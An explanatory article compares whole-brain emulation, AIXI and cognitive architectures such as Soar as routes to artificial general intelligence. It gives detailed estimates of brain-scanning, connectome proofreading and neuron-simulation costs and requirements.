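# Whole-brain emulation, AIXI and cognitive architectures as routes to artificial general intelligence

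## What the three proposals are and where they came from

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this generality with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. The goal is older than the term, which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book he published with Cassio Pennachin in 2007.

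Three research programmes, all older than today's large language models, offer ways to build artificial general intelligence. Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain in software. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an optimal agent, which researchers try to approximate with programs that real computers can run. A cognitive architecture is a fixed, hand-designed set of memories and processes that people then fill with knowledge.

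Each proposal for reaching AGI relies on nature or mathematics for part of the design, leaves the rest for engineers to build, and raises questions nobody has yet answered. Advocates of whole-brain emulation want to copy the brain's design. They need machines to scan the brain and run the copy, and they do not yet know how much of the brain's detail matters. Marcus Hutter based AIXI on probability theory and the theory of computation, but how to approximate it closely with a realistic amount of computing remains an open question. Allen Newell, who founded the cognitive architecture programme, started from regularities in human thought. His successors have to work out which mechanisms produce those regularities and where all the knowledge an architecture needs will come from.

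### Copying a brain

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals through branches called dendrites. When enough signals arrive together, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a spike makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with activity, and much of what a brain learns seems to be stored in those changes.

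*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning one brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In its terms, a simulation matches a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A longer diary would not help much. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that even a recording of everything a person sees, hears and does in a lifetime would contain under 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>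 bits, whereas a brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths, scattered among 10<sup>22</sup> possible connections.

The argument that a computer could do what a brain does rests on the universal computer, a machine that can run any program (any finite list of instructions) that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a universal computer can compute whatever a physical process can. If brains work by computing, then a computer can in principle compute the same thing. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this does not show the computation is feasible.

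Whole-brain emulation is attractive because it seems to need little theory. Its proponents hypothesise that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an account of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or how intelligence arises from it. They concede that some functional understanding is unavoidable, if only to tell relevant data from irrelevant.

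The idea began as speculation. In 1929, J. D. Bernal imagined that people would replace their brains piece by piece with artificial parts. Sandberg and Bostrom credit Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis, a 1989 technical report in which he predicted that a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* brought a technical version of the idea to a wider public. In May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a two-day meeting of specialists in brain scanning, computing and neurobiology (Oxford Martin School, *Workshop*, 2007). The 2008 roadmap came out of that meeting.

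"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" lists neuroscience, economics, personal survival and philosophy among the reasons to care about emulation, and does not present it mainly as a way to make AI. It contrasts emulation's well-defined goal with artificial intelligence, where nobody had a clear measure of the distance to success. Zanichelli and colleagues make the link to AI more explicit, reporting that some people hope for AI systems with a human-like architecture, which might be easier to align with human values. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

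### Defining the best possible agent

AIXI belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. An agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but that reward can be tied to any task, such as solving a puzzle or winning a game. Legg and Hutter chose this set-up because it needs no shared language, just as people can teach a dog a trick by rewarding it for the right move.

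In their example, a player bets on how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and the player has to find out which kind of coins these are.

Bayesian reasoning gives a rule for finding out. The player begins with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence. Suppose it is 80 per cent for fair coins and 20 per cent for coins that each land heads nine times in ten. Then two heads come up. Fair coins do that with probability 0.25 and the biased ones with probability 0.81. The update multiplies each prior by the matching probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

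0.2 × 0.81 / (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 0.45

One toss has raised the probability of the biased hypothesis from 20 to 45 per cent, which is enough to change the right action. Before the toss, guessing one head was worth about 44 cents on average and guessing two heads about 36. Now guessing one head is worth about 36 cents and guessing two heads about 50.

An agent facing a real problem does not start with two hypotheses and a prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a solution for pure prediction, which was to consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express and give more weight to shorter programs. A year later Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Decision theorists, meanwhile, had worked out how an agent should act over many steps when it knows the probabilities. *Open Problems in Universal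 Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes decision theory and Solomonoff's theory of induction as otherwise unconnected.

In 2000, Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with decision theory in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He replaced the true probabilities that decision theory requires with Solomonoff's mixture of hypotheses, so the resulting agent needs no prior information about its particular world. He named it AIξ, later AIXI, and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In the abstract, he also acknowledged the major drawback that no computer can compute it. In December, he made the same claim and the same admission in a second paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. AIXI is thus completely defined, but any practical use depends on approximating it.

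### Designing a mind's fixed parts

Newell came to the problem from both psychology and early AI. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) dates his use of computer simulation to study the mind from the autumn of 1955. This work first produced the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, two of the earliest AI programs, along with a chess program. He then concentrated on why such programs were too inflexible to extend into a general theory of the mind. His last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), grew largely out of his 1987 William James Lectures. He wanted psychologists to stop explaining one laboratory result at a time and attempt theories of cognition as a whole. He did not think the field was ready to settle on a single theory, and he offered Soar, a system he and his colleagues had been developing for almost a decade, as an example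 of what one could look like.

These systems rely mostly on working memory and production rules. Working memory is the small, changing store of what the agent currently perceives, wants and considers. A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the contents of that store. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives the example of a robot with a rule that marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than eight inches away. Other rules can then use the mark without measuring again. Such rules are knowledge, and they differ from task to task. The architecture stores, matches and learns the rules; it stays the same across tasks, and people who build Soar agents never touch its code.

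Laird, who has led Soar's development for decades, says it rests on the hypothesis that there are enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture what the human mind does. Soar is therefore not committed to simulating neurons. If he is right, most of the detail that a brain emulator would copy is unnecessary. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed ACT-R, which along with Soar is one of the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. ACT-R's users put more emphasis on modelling human behaviour closely and on linking parts of the model to structures in the brain, while Soar's users have mostly built working AI agents.

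### What each route would count as success

"What people can do" leaves open which people, which tasks and how well, and the three programmes fill the gaps differently.

The natural standard for emulation is likeness to a person. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked several success criteria. One of the higher ones is an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, and a still higher one is an emulation that can do all the tasks of some normally human job. They admitted that the job criterion was hard to make precise and left it out of their main analysis. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI was also human-based, covering systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, similarly uses AGI to mean a system at about the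 median human level on most cognitive tasks.

Legg and Hutter wanted a standard for intelligence that made no reference to people. They pointed out that an IQ score only ranks someone within a group, and that machines may differ from one another by orders of magnitude. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then chose the widest range they could handle, which was every environment whose probabilities a computer can compute, and gave simpler environments more weight. Without the computability condition, the range would have included environments that nobody can describe in finite terms or run as a test, and most of these would have had little structure for an agent to learn.

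AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure by construction. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure is also limited as a definition of AGI because it provides a scale but no threshold. Genewein and colleagues use it as background but rely on the median human to define where AGI begins.

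The architecture programme fits best with definitions that list the functions of a human mind and require all of them. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, name ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, they would compare a system's score with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and weight them equally in a score where 100 per cent means AGI.

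The two lists of ten differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics, reading and writing, and speed a tenth of the score each. Burnell and colleagues treat speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware, and give metacognition and social cognition their own entries. Equal weighting is also a choice, and different weights would change every total.

The same machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. A faithful emulation of someone who left school at twelve would perform like a person but might still fall short of a well-educated adult. A fully designed architecture with empty memories would have a part for every function but could do almost nothing. Burnell and colleagues explicitly judge what a system accomplishes and ignore how it does so, so a machine could also pass their tests without having anything that a designer of Soar would recognise as a working memory.

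Definitions also disagree about whether general intelligence requires initiative. Goertzel and Pennachin's book required a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition based on psychological tests leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether good answers to prompts are enough. This question matters a great deal for language models but hardly arises for an emulated person or an AIXI-like agent, since both would be acting all the time.

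### The systems that now set the standard

A large language model is an artificial neural network, loosely based on networks of neurons, with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its developers feed it text in short pieces called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and one eighth gives three bits. The training procedure then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across a large part of the internet's text. Afterwards developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. They also let it use extra computation on intermediate steps before it answers.

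None of this required a brain scan, a computable version of AIXI or a hand-designed set of memories. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent success of AI to scaling (larger models, more data and more computing power), and they grant that the theory of AIXI has arguably not been a main driver of it. They also say that today's models are still weak at learning continually from new experience, handling very long contexts and planning robustly. Even so, the most capable general systems of late 2026 are language models combined with tools and with software that lets them act over many steps. Anyone who now argues for emulation, AIXI or a cognitive architecture therefore has to show what that route could deliver that these systems cannot, or could deliver sooner or more dependably.

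## The case for copying a brain, and what scanning one requires

The central argument for whole-brain emulation as a route to AGI is that human brains already have general intelligence. This shows that general intelligence is physically possible in about 1.3 kilograms of tissue, and a faithful enough copy of that tissue would be intelligent too. Whoever made the copy would need to understand the brain's parts, but not intelligence itself.

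The argument shows that a good enough copy would be intelligent, but not that copying is the only or quickest route to intelligence. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a contributor to the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, compares large language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. The advantage of copying over inventing is that the design already works. The essay's author once shared the hope that brain-like AI would be easier to align with human values, but is now less certain because AI is developing so fast. The essay also suggests a more modest use for brain models, which is to find out how evolution solved computational problems so that engineers can borrow the solutions.

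The argument for copying a brain has three premises: intelligence depends on processes in the brain, a computer can carry out those processes, and a model can leave out most of the brain's physical detail and still think.

Doubts about the link between mind and brain mostly concern consciousness. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collects the views of six brain researchers at MIT. One of them, Alan Jasanoff, argues that even a complete map of the brain's neurons and their interactions would not easily explain why experiences feel the way they do. He may be right, but a machine can qualify as an AGI without feeling anything. Caitlin Lienkaemper says that she is her body as much as her thoughts. She is talking about what makes a life meaningful, but a brain also needs a body for a practical reason, because it cannot perceive or act without senses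 and muscles. Researchers who want to emulate a brain therefore plan to connect the model to a virtual body, which would supply simulated sensations and carry out the brain's commands.

The physical Church–Turing thesis supports the claim that a computer can do what a brain does, and there is more direct evidence for single neurons. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical currents in a squid's giant axon, and a computer that solves these equations reproduces the shape and threshold of real spikes. Nobody has demonstrated anything comparable for a whole brain, so the claim is still an extrapolation.

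Most of the disagreement is about how much detail an emulation needs. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brains at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that some researchers think recordings of neural activity will be enough, while others insist on biophysical accuracy. He said there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. If an emulation has to include every molecule, it will be impractical to build, even if the argument for it holds in principle.

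### How much detail makes a copy

An emulation has to work through the same internal causes as the original. The language model trained on a diary does not, so it is only a simulation. A simulation of this kind can do very well in situations like those in its data, but Zanichelli and colleagues think it is likely to fail in new ones. The distinction is about how a model works, not how intelligent it is. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons classes today's language models as simulations but says they have surpassed people in many cognitive tasks.

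"The same internal causes" has to mean the same down to some level of detail, since a computer and a brain are made of different things. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels range from networks of spiking neurons down to the random movements of every molecule. Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's biology on seven separate dimensions, because a model can be exact in one respect and crude in another, such as having a perfect wiring diagram but no ability to learn.

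| Dimension | Crudest grade | Middle grade | Strictest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented connections | Statistical rules from biological studies | Complete, verified connectome |
| Scale | Small circuit | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Several subclasses of neuron | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Synapses that change strength with activity | Full plasticity, including growth and pruning of connections |
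| Neuron model | Undefined units | Point neurons | Neurons with several compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several modulators | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Scale of individual spikes | Microseconds or faster |

A point neuron has no spatial extent. It sums its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A compartment model divides the cell into pieces, each with its own voltage, so a signal arriving at the tip of a dendrite can have a different effect from one arriving near the cell body. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. They act more slowly and broadly than a single synapse.

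Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the minimum a model needs to count as an emulation. Schons, who led the work on their report, lists similar minimum requirements: a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, diverse neural and non-neural cells, growth and pruning of connections, multi-compartment neurons, interacting neuromodulators with feedback, timing to the millisecond, and a virtual body. To be called "whole brain", a model must also include at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. A model could meet all these requirements and still be inaccurate, because accuracy depends on how well its predictions match the real brain. The Asimov Press essay has a shorter list, which omits multi-compartment neurons, and its author knows of no existing model that satisfies even that one.

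This demanding list is the minimum for a faithful copy, but nobody has shown that a brain needs every item on it to be intelligent. Someone who wants an AGI rather than a replica of a particular person could use a cruder model, provided it could still learn and reason.

No one has shown that the list is complete, either. Zanichelli and colleagues say that ion concentrations, gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) and the diffusion of signalling molecules could also be necessary. They leave open whether an emulator would have to track individual molecules and the shapes they take.

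The case for including at least some molecules is strong. A wiring diagram records that one neuron connects to another, but the effect of that connection depends on which transmitter the first cell releases and which receptors the second one has. Davy Deng, also at MIT, concludes that the diagram alone does not contain enough information, because researchers have long had a complete one for the worm *C. elegans* and still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. The worm is good evidence that wiring is not enough, but it is less helpful in showing whether the gap lies in the chemistry, the recordings or the modelling.

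Neuromodulators are harder to deal with because they move and change. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and researchers have validated fluorescent sensors for about 12 to 15 of them. A scan of dead tissue can show where the receptors are, but not how much dopamine was circulating at a given moment when the brain was alive. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, already show up in the scans, and software can trace them as it traces neurons, but Schons says their effect on the brain's computations is poorly understood. Including them would therefore add little work to scanning and an unknown amount to modelling.

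Zanichelli and colleagues think experiments should settle all this. They propose collecting every kind of data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which factors a faithful emulation needs before anyone pays to emulate a mammal. This order is practical because scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovers it should have labelled a certain receptor may be unable to go back and do so.

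### From living tissue to a wiring diagram

Every method that can map a whole brain's synapses works on dead tissue. Technicians kill the animal and infuse its brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then remove the brain and cut it into pieces small enough for the equipment.

The smallest parts of a neuron determine how sharp the images have to be. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To trace these axons and recognise synapses, researchers need voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, about 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. Ordinary light microscopes are too coarse because they cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres.

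To image brain tissue with an electron microscope, technicians first stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes visible. They then either cut the block into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one, or repeatedly image the face of the block and remove a thin layer. An ion beam can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres. The fastest machines scan with 91 electron beams at once and reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues put the realistic rate at 100 to 200 million voxels per second, after allowing for downtime and sample changes. A single advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. The images show shape in great detail but hardly any chemistry. They help somewhat in telling excitatory from inhibitory neurons, but they do not identify receptors or ion channels.

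Expansion microscopy enlarges the specimen so that a light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. Technicians embed a slice of brain in a gel that swells in water, pulling the tissue's molecules apart. A twentyfold expansion widens a 50-nanometre axon to a thousandth of a millimetre, which is large enough to resolve. Routine protocols expand tissue 4 to 16 times, and newer ones reach 40.

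LICONN, an expansion method from 2025, can distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart across the image and 50 in depth, which is enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. But it is slow. It recorded 17 million voxels per second and needed 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, whereas a 91-beam electron microscope would take about 80. However, the LICONN team used a standard and relatively cheap light microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no reason the same gel wouldn't work with faster optics.

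The strongest argument for expansion microscopy is that researchers can attach fluorescent antibodies to chosen proteins and see them in the same images as the wiring. With LICONN, they distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses and located gap junctions, which electron microscopy usually misses. Other protocols can show about 20 proteins. If the molecular details matter as much as Deng thinks, seeing the proteins is a bigger advantage than speed.

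X-rays, the remaining option, penetrate much thicker pieces of tissue. An international consortium plans to use them to image an entire human brain at 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. Other groups have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples.

Software then aligns the images and joins the pieces. For the newest map of a fly's nervous system, Google used a generative model to smooth over the seams between blocks of tissue, as Michał Januszewski of Google Research explains in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. This makes the later steps easier, though whatever the model draws across a seam is inferred rather than observed. Neural networks then segment the images, assigning voxels to cells. Schons says that in 2022 this processing would have taken 1,000 graphics chips 226 years for one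 mouse brain, and that better algorithms and chips have cut the time to a year or two.

The networks make two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several, and a merge joins neurons that are separate. Even very rare mistakes are a serious problem because axons are so long compared with the sections. Schons gives the example of an error rate of 0.001 per cent. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections of 20 nanometres. If the software has one chance in 100,000 of going wrong at each section, independently of the others, it follows the whole axon correctly with probability

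(1 − 0.00001)<sup>50,000</sup> ≈ 0.61

For an axon one centimetre long, the probability is below 0.01. Larger brains have longer axons, so a program that works well enough on a fly brain can be useless on a human one.

People therefore have to proofread, which takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. In 2023 this labour accounted for over 95 per cent of the cost of mapping mouse tissue with electron microscopes. The two ideas for eliminating most of it are to improve the software and to improve the tissue.

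The software approach is PATHFINDER, which Google Research released as a preprint in 2025. It first generates many possible ways to assemble a neuron from its fragments. Another model, which processes a larger region, then evaluates which assembly has the shape of a plausible neuron. Using PATHFINDER, a proofreader can reportedly check 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, 84 times the rate of about 800 that Schons derives from earlier estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this result comes from high-quality images of one type and still needs to be validated on other types.

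E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying the other approach, protein barcoding. Its researchers engineer neurons so that each makes a random combination of 20 marker proteins, then read the combination with successive rounds of antibodies. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even if the section between them is missing. This would make tracing errors easy to find and allow coarser images.

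Twenty markers, each present or absent, give 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, barcodes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so around 70 would share each barcode. Researchers should usually be able to tell these apart by position, because they will mostly be far from each other. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers in a human brain, about 10 million of the 80 billion neurons would have the same barcode as a cell they share a synapse with.

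Delivering the genes for the markers is the harder problem. Viruses usually carry them, and a recent one designed for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so barcoding a human brain would require doctors to alter genes throughout a living person's brain. The method therefore looks far better suited to mice than to copying a particular person.

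### What researchers have mapped

| Animal | Part mapped | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | About 300 | Complete; first version in 1986 |
| Fruit fly, female | Whole brain | About 140,000 | Complete since 2024 |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 | Complete; published September 2026 |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain | About 100,000 | Imaged and segmented; proofreading unfinished |
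| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons proofread |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 cells | 104 cells proofread at first release |

The worm's connectome took the longest to map for the animal's size. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly map, was a student at the Cambridge laboratory where the work began. He told reporters that his colleagues bought a giant computer to assemble the connectome and took about two years to realise that it was nowhere near powerful enough. They instead printed the images on photographic paper and traced the neurons with coloured markers. Their 1986 map combined several worms, and later teams have mapped individual worms of both sexes and at different stages of development. Researchers have also completed the connectome of a fruit fly larva.

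Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the map of the male fly's nervous system as the largest brain map to date. Unlike the 2024 map of a female, it covers the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, as well as the brain. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the project's scientists next want to map the brains of larval zebrafish and of adult *Danionella*, a tiny relative. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) gives 124.2 million proofread connections for the fly, while International Business Times Australia gives more than 300 million, so the two outlets may be counting different things.

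The effort behind that map is a useful check on forecasts for larger brains. RedState reports that the team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, ran seven electron microscopes for more than a year, and estimated the proofreading at 44 person-years. The tissue totalled 0.054 cubic millimetres. At 2,000 working hours a year, the proofreaders covered about 600 cubic micrometres an hour, close to the baseline that PATHFINDER claims to improve on 84-fold.

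A mouse brain has about 9,300 times the volume of a fly brain, so imaging one at the fly project's pace would take more than 65,000 microscopes running for a year. The figure of about 80 depends on multi-beam machines that are hundreds of times faster.

Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution or produced its connectome. The cubic millimetre of visual cortex is about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and the consortium that mapped it spent $100 million on a dataset that also includes recordings of the living neurons. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began an effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033. Researchers estimate that the full map will take another 10 to 15 years, according to the McGovern Institute.

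The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. At 1.05 cubic millimetres, it is less than a millionth of a 1,200 cm³ brain, or about 0.00009 per cent. Zanichelli and colleagues give the percentage as 0.00007 in one place and 0.000001 in another, and only the larger figure is about right. The sample still produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data. Software found around 150 million synapses in it, and expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected.

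### What a whole human brain would take

A centimetre is a million times 10 nanometres, so a cubic centimetre contains 10<sup>18</sup> voxels 10 nanometres wide, and a brain of 1,200 cm³ contains 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, though Schons puts it at tens to hundreds of zettabytes. Researchers have compressed images of this kind by a factor of 128 without harming the reconstruction, which would reduce the images of one human brain to about 19 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte). A large commercial data centre can hold several exabytes, so storage would be expensive but would not stop the project.

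Imaging is much harder. The estimate for a mouse is simple to reproduce. Its 500 cubic millimetres contain 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels, and a multi-beam microscope that manages 200 million per second needs 2.5 billion seconds for them, or about 80 years. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate in 2023 that comes to 100 microscope-years: 20 machines running for five years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, which gives

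80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years, or 100 × 2,400 = 240,000

To finish in ten years, a project would need roughly 19,000 to 24,000 of these machines running day and night. Only a handful of facilities now have more than one or two. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine plants the size of semiconductor factories. Expansion microscopy would allow cheaper instruments, but there would be a far greater volume of tissue to handle. Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would occupy about 18 cubic metres and weigh around 19 tonnes.

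Proofreading a human connectome would be impossible at anything like present speeds. Even at PATHFINDER's 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, a human brain would take almost 18 billion hours, or about nine million person-years. A mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years, which a large project could just about manage. A human connectome therefore requires software whose output people hardly ever need to check.

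The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen steeply, but so far only for small animals. According to Schons, it was about $16,500 for the first worm, $214 for the fly and $100 for the zebrafish larva, while a rodent neuron often still costs about $1,000 because it is larger and more complicated. Reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price and ten times as much at the rodent price. The price would have to fall to about ten cents per neuron for a human connectome to cost roughly as much as the Human Genome Project or the James Webb Space Telescope, which Schons puts at around $10 billion each.

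Whether the cost can fall that far depends partly on how believable the new estimates for the mouse are. Asimov Press reports that Wellcome's 2023 study estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading, and up to 17 years for the whole project. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study but put proofreading at only "upwards of $1 billion". According to the Asimov Press essay, a complete mouse connectome may now be possible in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, barcoding and PATHFINDER. Schons estimates less than $50 million, assuming that proofreading almost disappears and that the cost of the equipment is spread over several mouse brains.

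PATHFINDER alone would not bring the price down to $100 million. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 leaves $83 million to $250 million, and the unchanged cost of imaging brings the total to about $280 million to $550 million. The rest of the saving has to come from cheaper microscopes and further automation, and nobody has yet combined these methods on anything close to a whole mouse brain. The lower estimates also come from the same small group of people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, a measured result supports a large part of the fall in estimated cost since 2023, and even $550 million would be a small fraction of Wellcome's original total.

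These estimates all assume a single greyscale image of each point in the brain. Each additional protein needs its own label and image, so 30 labels would mean 30 times the raw data, or about 72 zettabytes for a human brain before compression. The price of a scan will depend heavily on how many molecules turn out to need labelling, unless software can infer the labels from the shapes of the cells, as the LICONN team did for a few synaptic proteins.

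## From a wiring diagram to a running brain

To turn a finished connectome into a program, modellers need an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs and a value for every parameter in that equation. They have had good equations for decades, but they lack most of the values, as well as reliable rules for how a living brain keeps changing them.

### Equations for a neuron

Modellers store the wiring as a matrix, A, in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if neuron j is inhibitory. Nearly all the entries are zero, because only about 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs of neurons in a fly's brain have a synapse between them.

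The simplest common model of a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a type of point neuron. It has one changing quantity, the voltage u across the cell's membrane:

τ du/dt = −(u − u<sub>rest</sub>) + R I(t)

Here u<sub>rest</sub> is the resting voltage, I(t) is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When u reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Suppose the threshold is 10 millivolts above rest, τ is 20 milliseconds, and a steady current would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts. The neuron reaches its threshold every 20 × ln 2 ≈ 14 milliseconds, so it fires about 72 times a second. A current that could raise the voltage by only 9 millivolts would never make it fire.

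In a network, most of a neuron's input current comes from other neurons. Each spike in neuron j sends neuron i a pulse whose size is proportional to A<sub>ij</sub> times the strength of a single synapse. In better models, the pulse rises and fades over several milliseconds instead of arriving all at once. The program typically advances every neuron in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can require only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond.

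The low cost comes from ignoring the cell's shape and its ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane. A multi-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model includes both. In piece k of the neuron, the voltage V<sub>k</sub> follows

C dV<sub>k</sub>/dt = −g<sub>Na</sub>m<sup>3</sup>h(V<sub>k</sub> − E<sub>Na</sub>) − g<sub>K</sub>n<sup>4</sup>(V<sub>k</sub> − E<sub>K</sub>) − g<sub>L</sub>(V<sub>k</sub> − E<sub>L</sub>) + g<sub>c</sub>(V<sub>k−1</sub> − V<sub>k</sub>) + g<sub>c</sub>(V<sub>k+1</sub> − V<sub>k</sub>) + I<sub>k</sub>

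C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first three terms on the right are the currents through sodium channels, through potassium channels and through a constant leak. Each g is a conductance, and each E is the voltage at which its current changes direction. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own voltage-dependent equation. The two terms with g<sub>c</sub> are the currents from the neighbouring pieces.

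This neuron's spikes result from its channels opening and closing, not from a set rule, and they have a realistic shape and a threshold that can vary. A branch can also produce its own local spike, or respond strongly only when two signals reach it together, which a point neuron cannot do. Simulating each compartment takes a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, though some models have thousands.

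### What the wiring diagram leaves out

The matrix gives the number of synapses between any two neurons. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of what the matrix leaves out: how much current each synapse passes, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells on either side. These can matter as much as the wiring. In the example above, doubling the threshold would silence the neuron without changing any connections.

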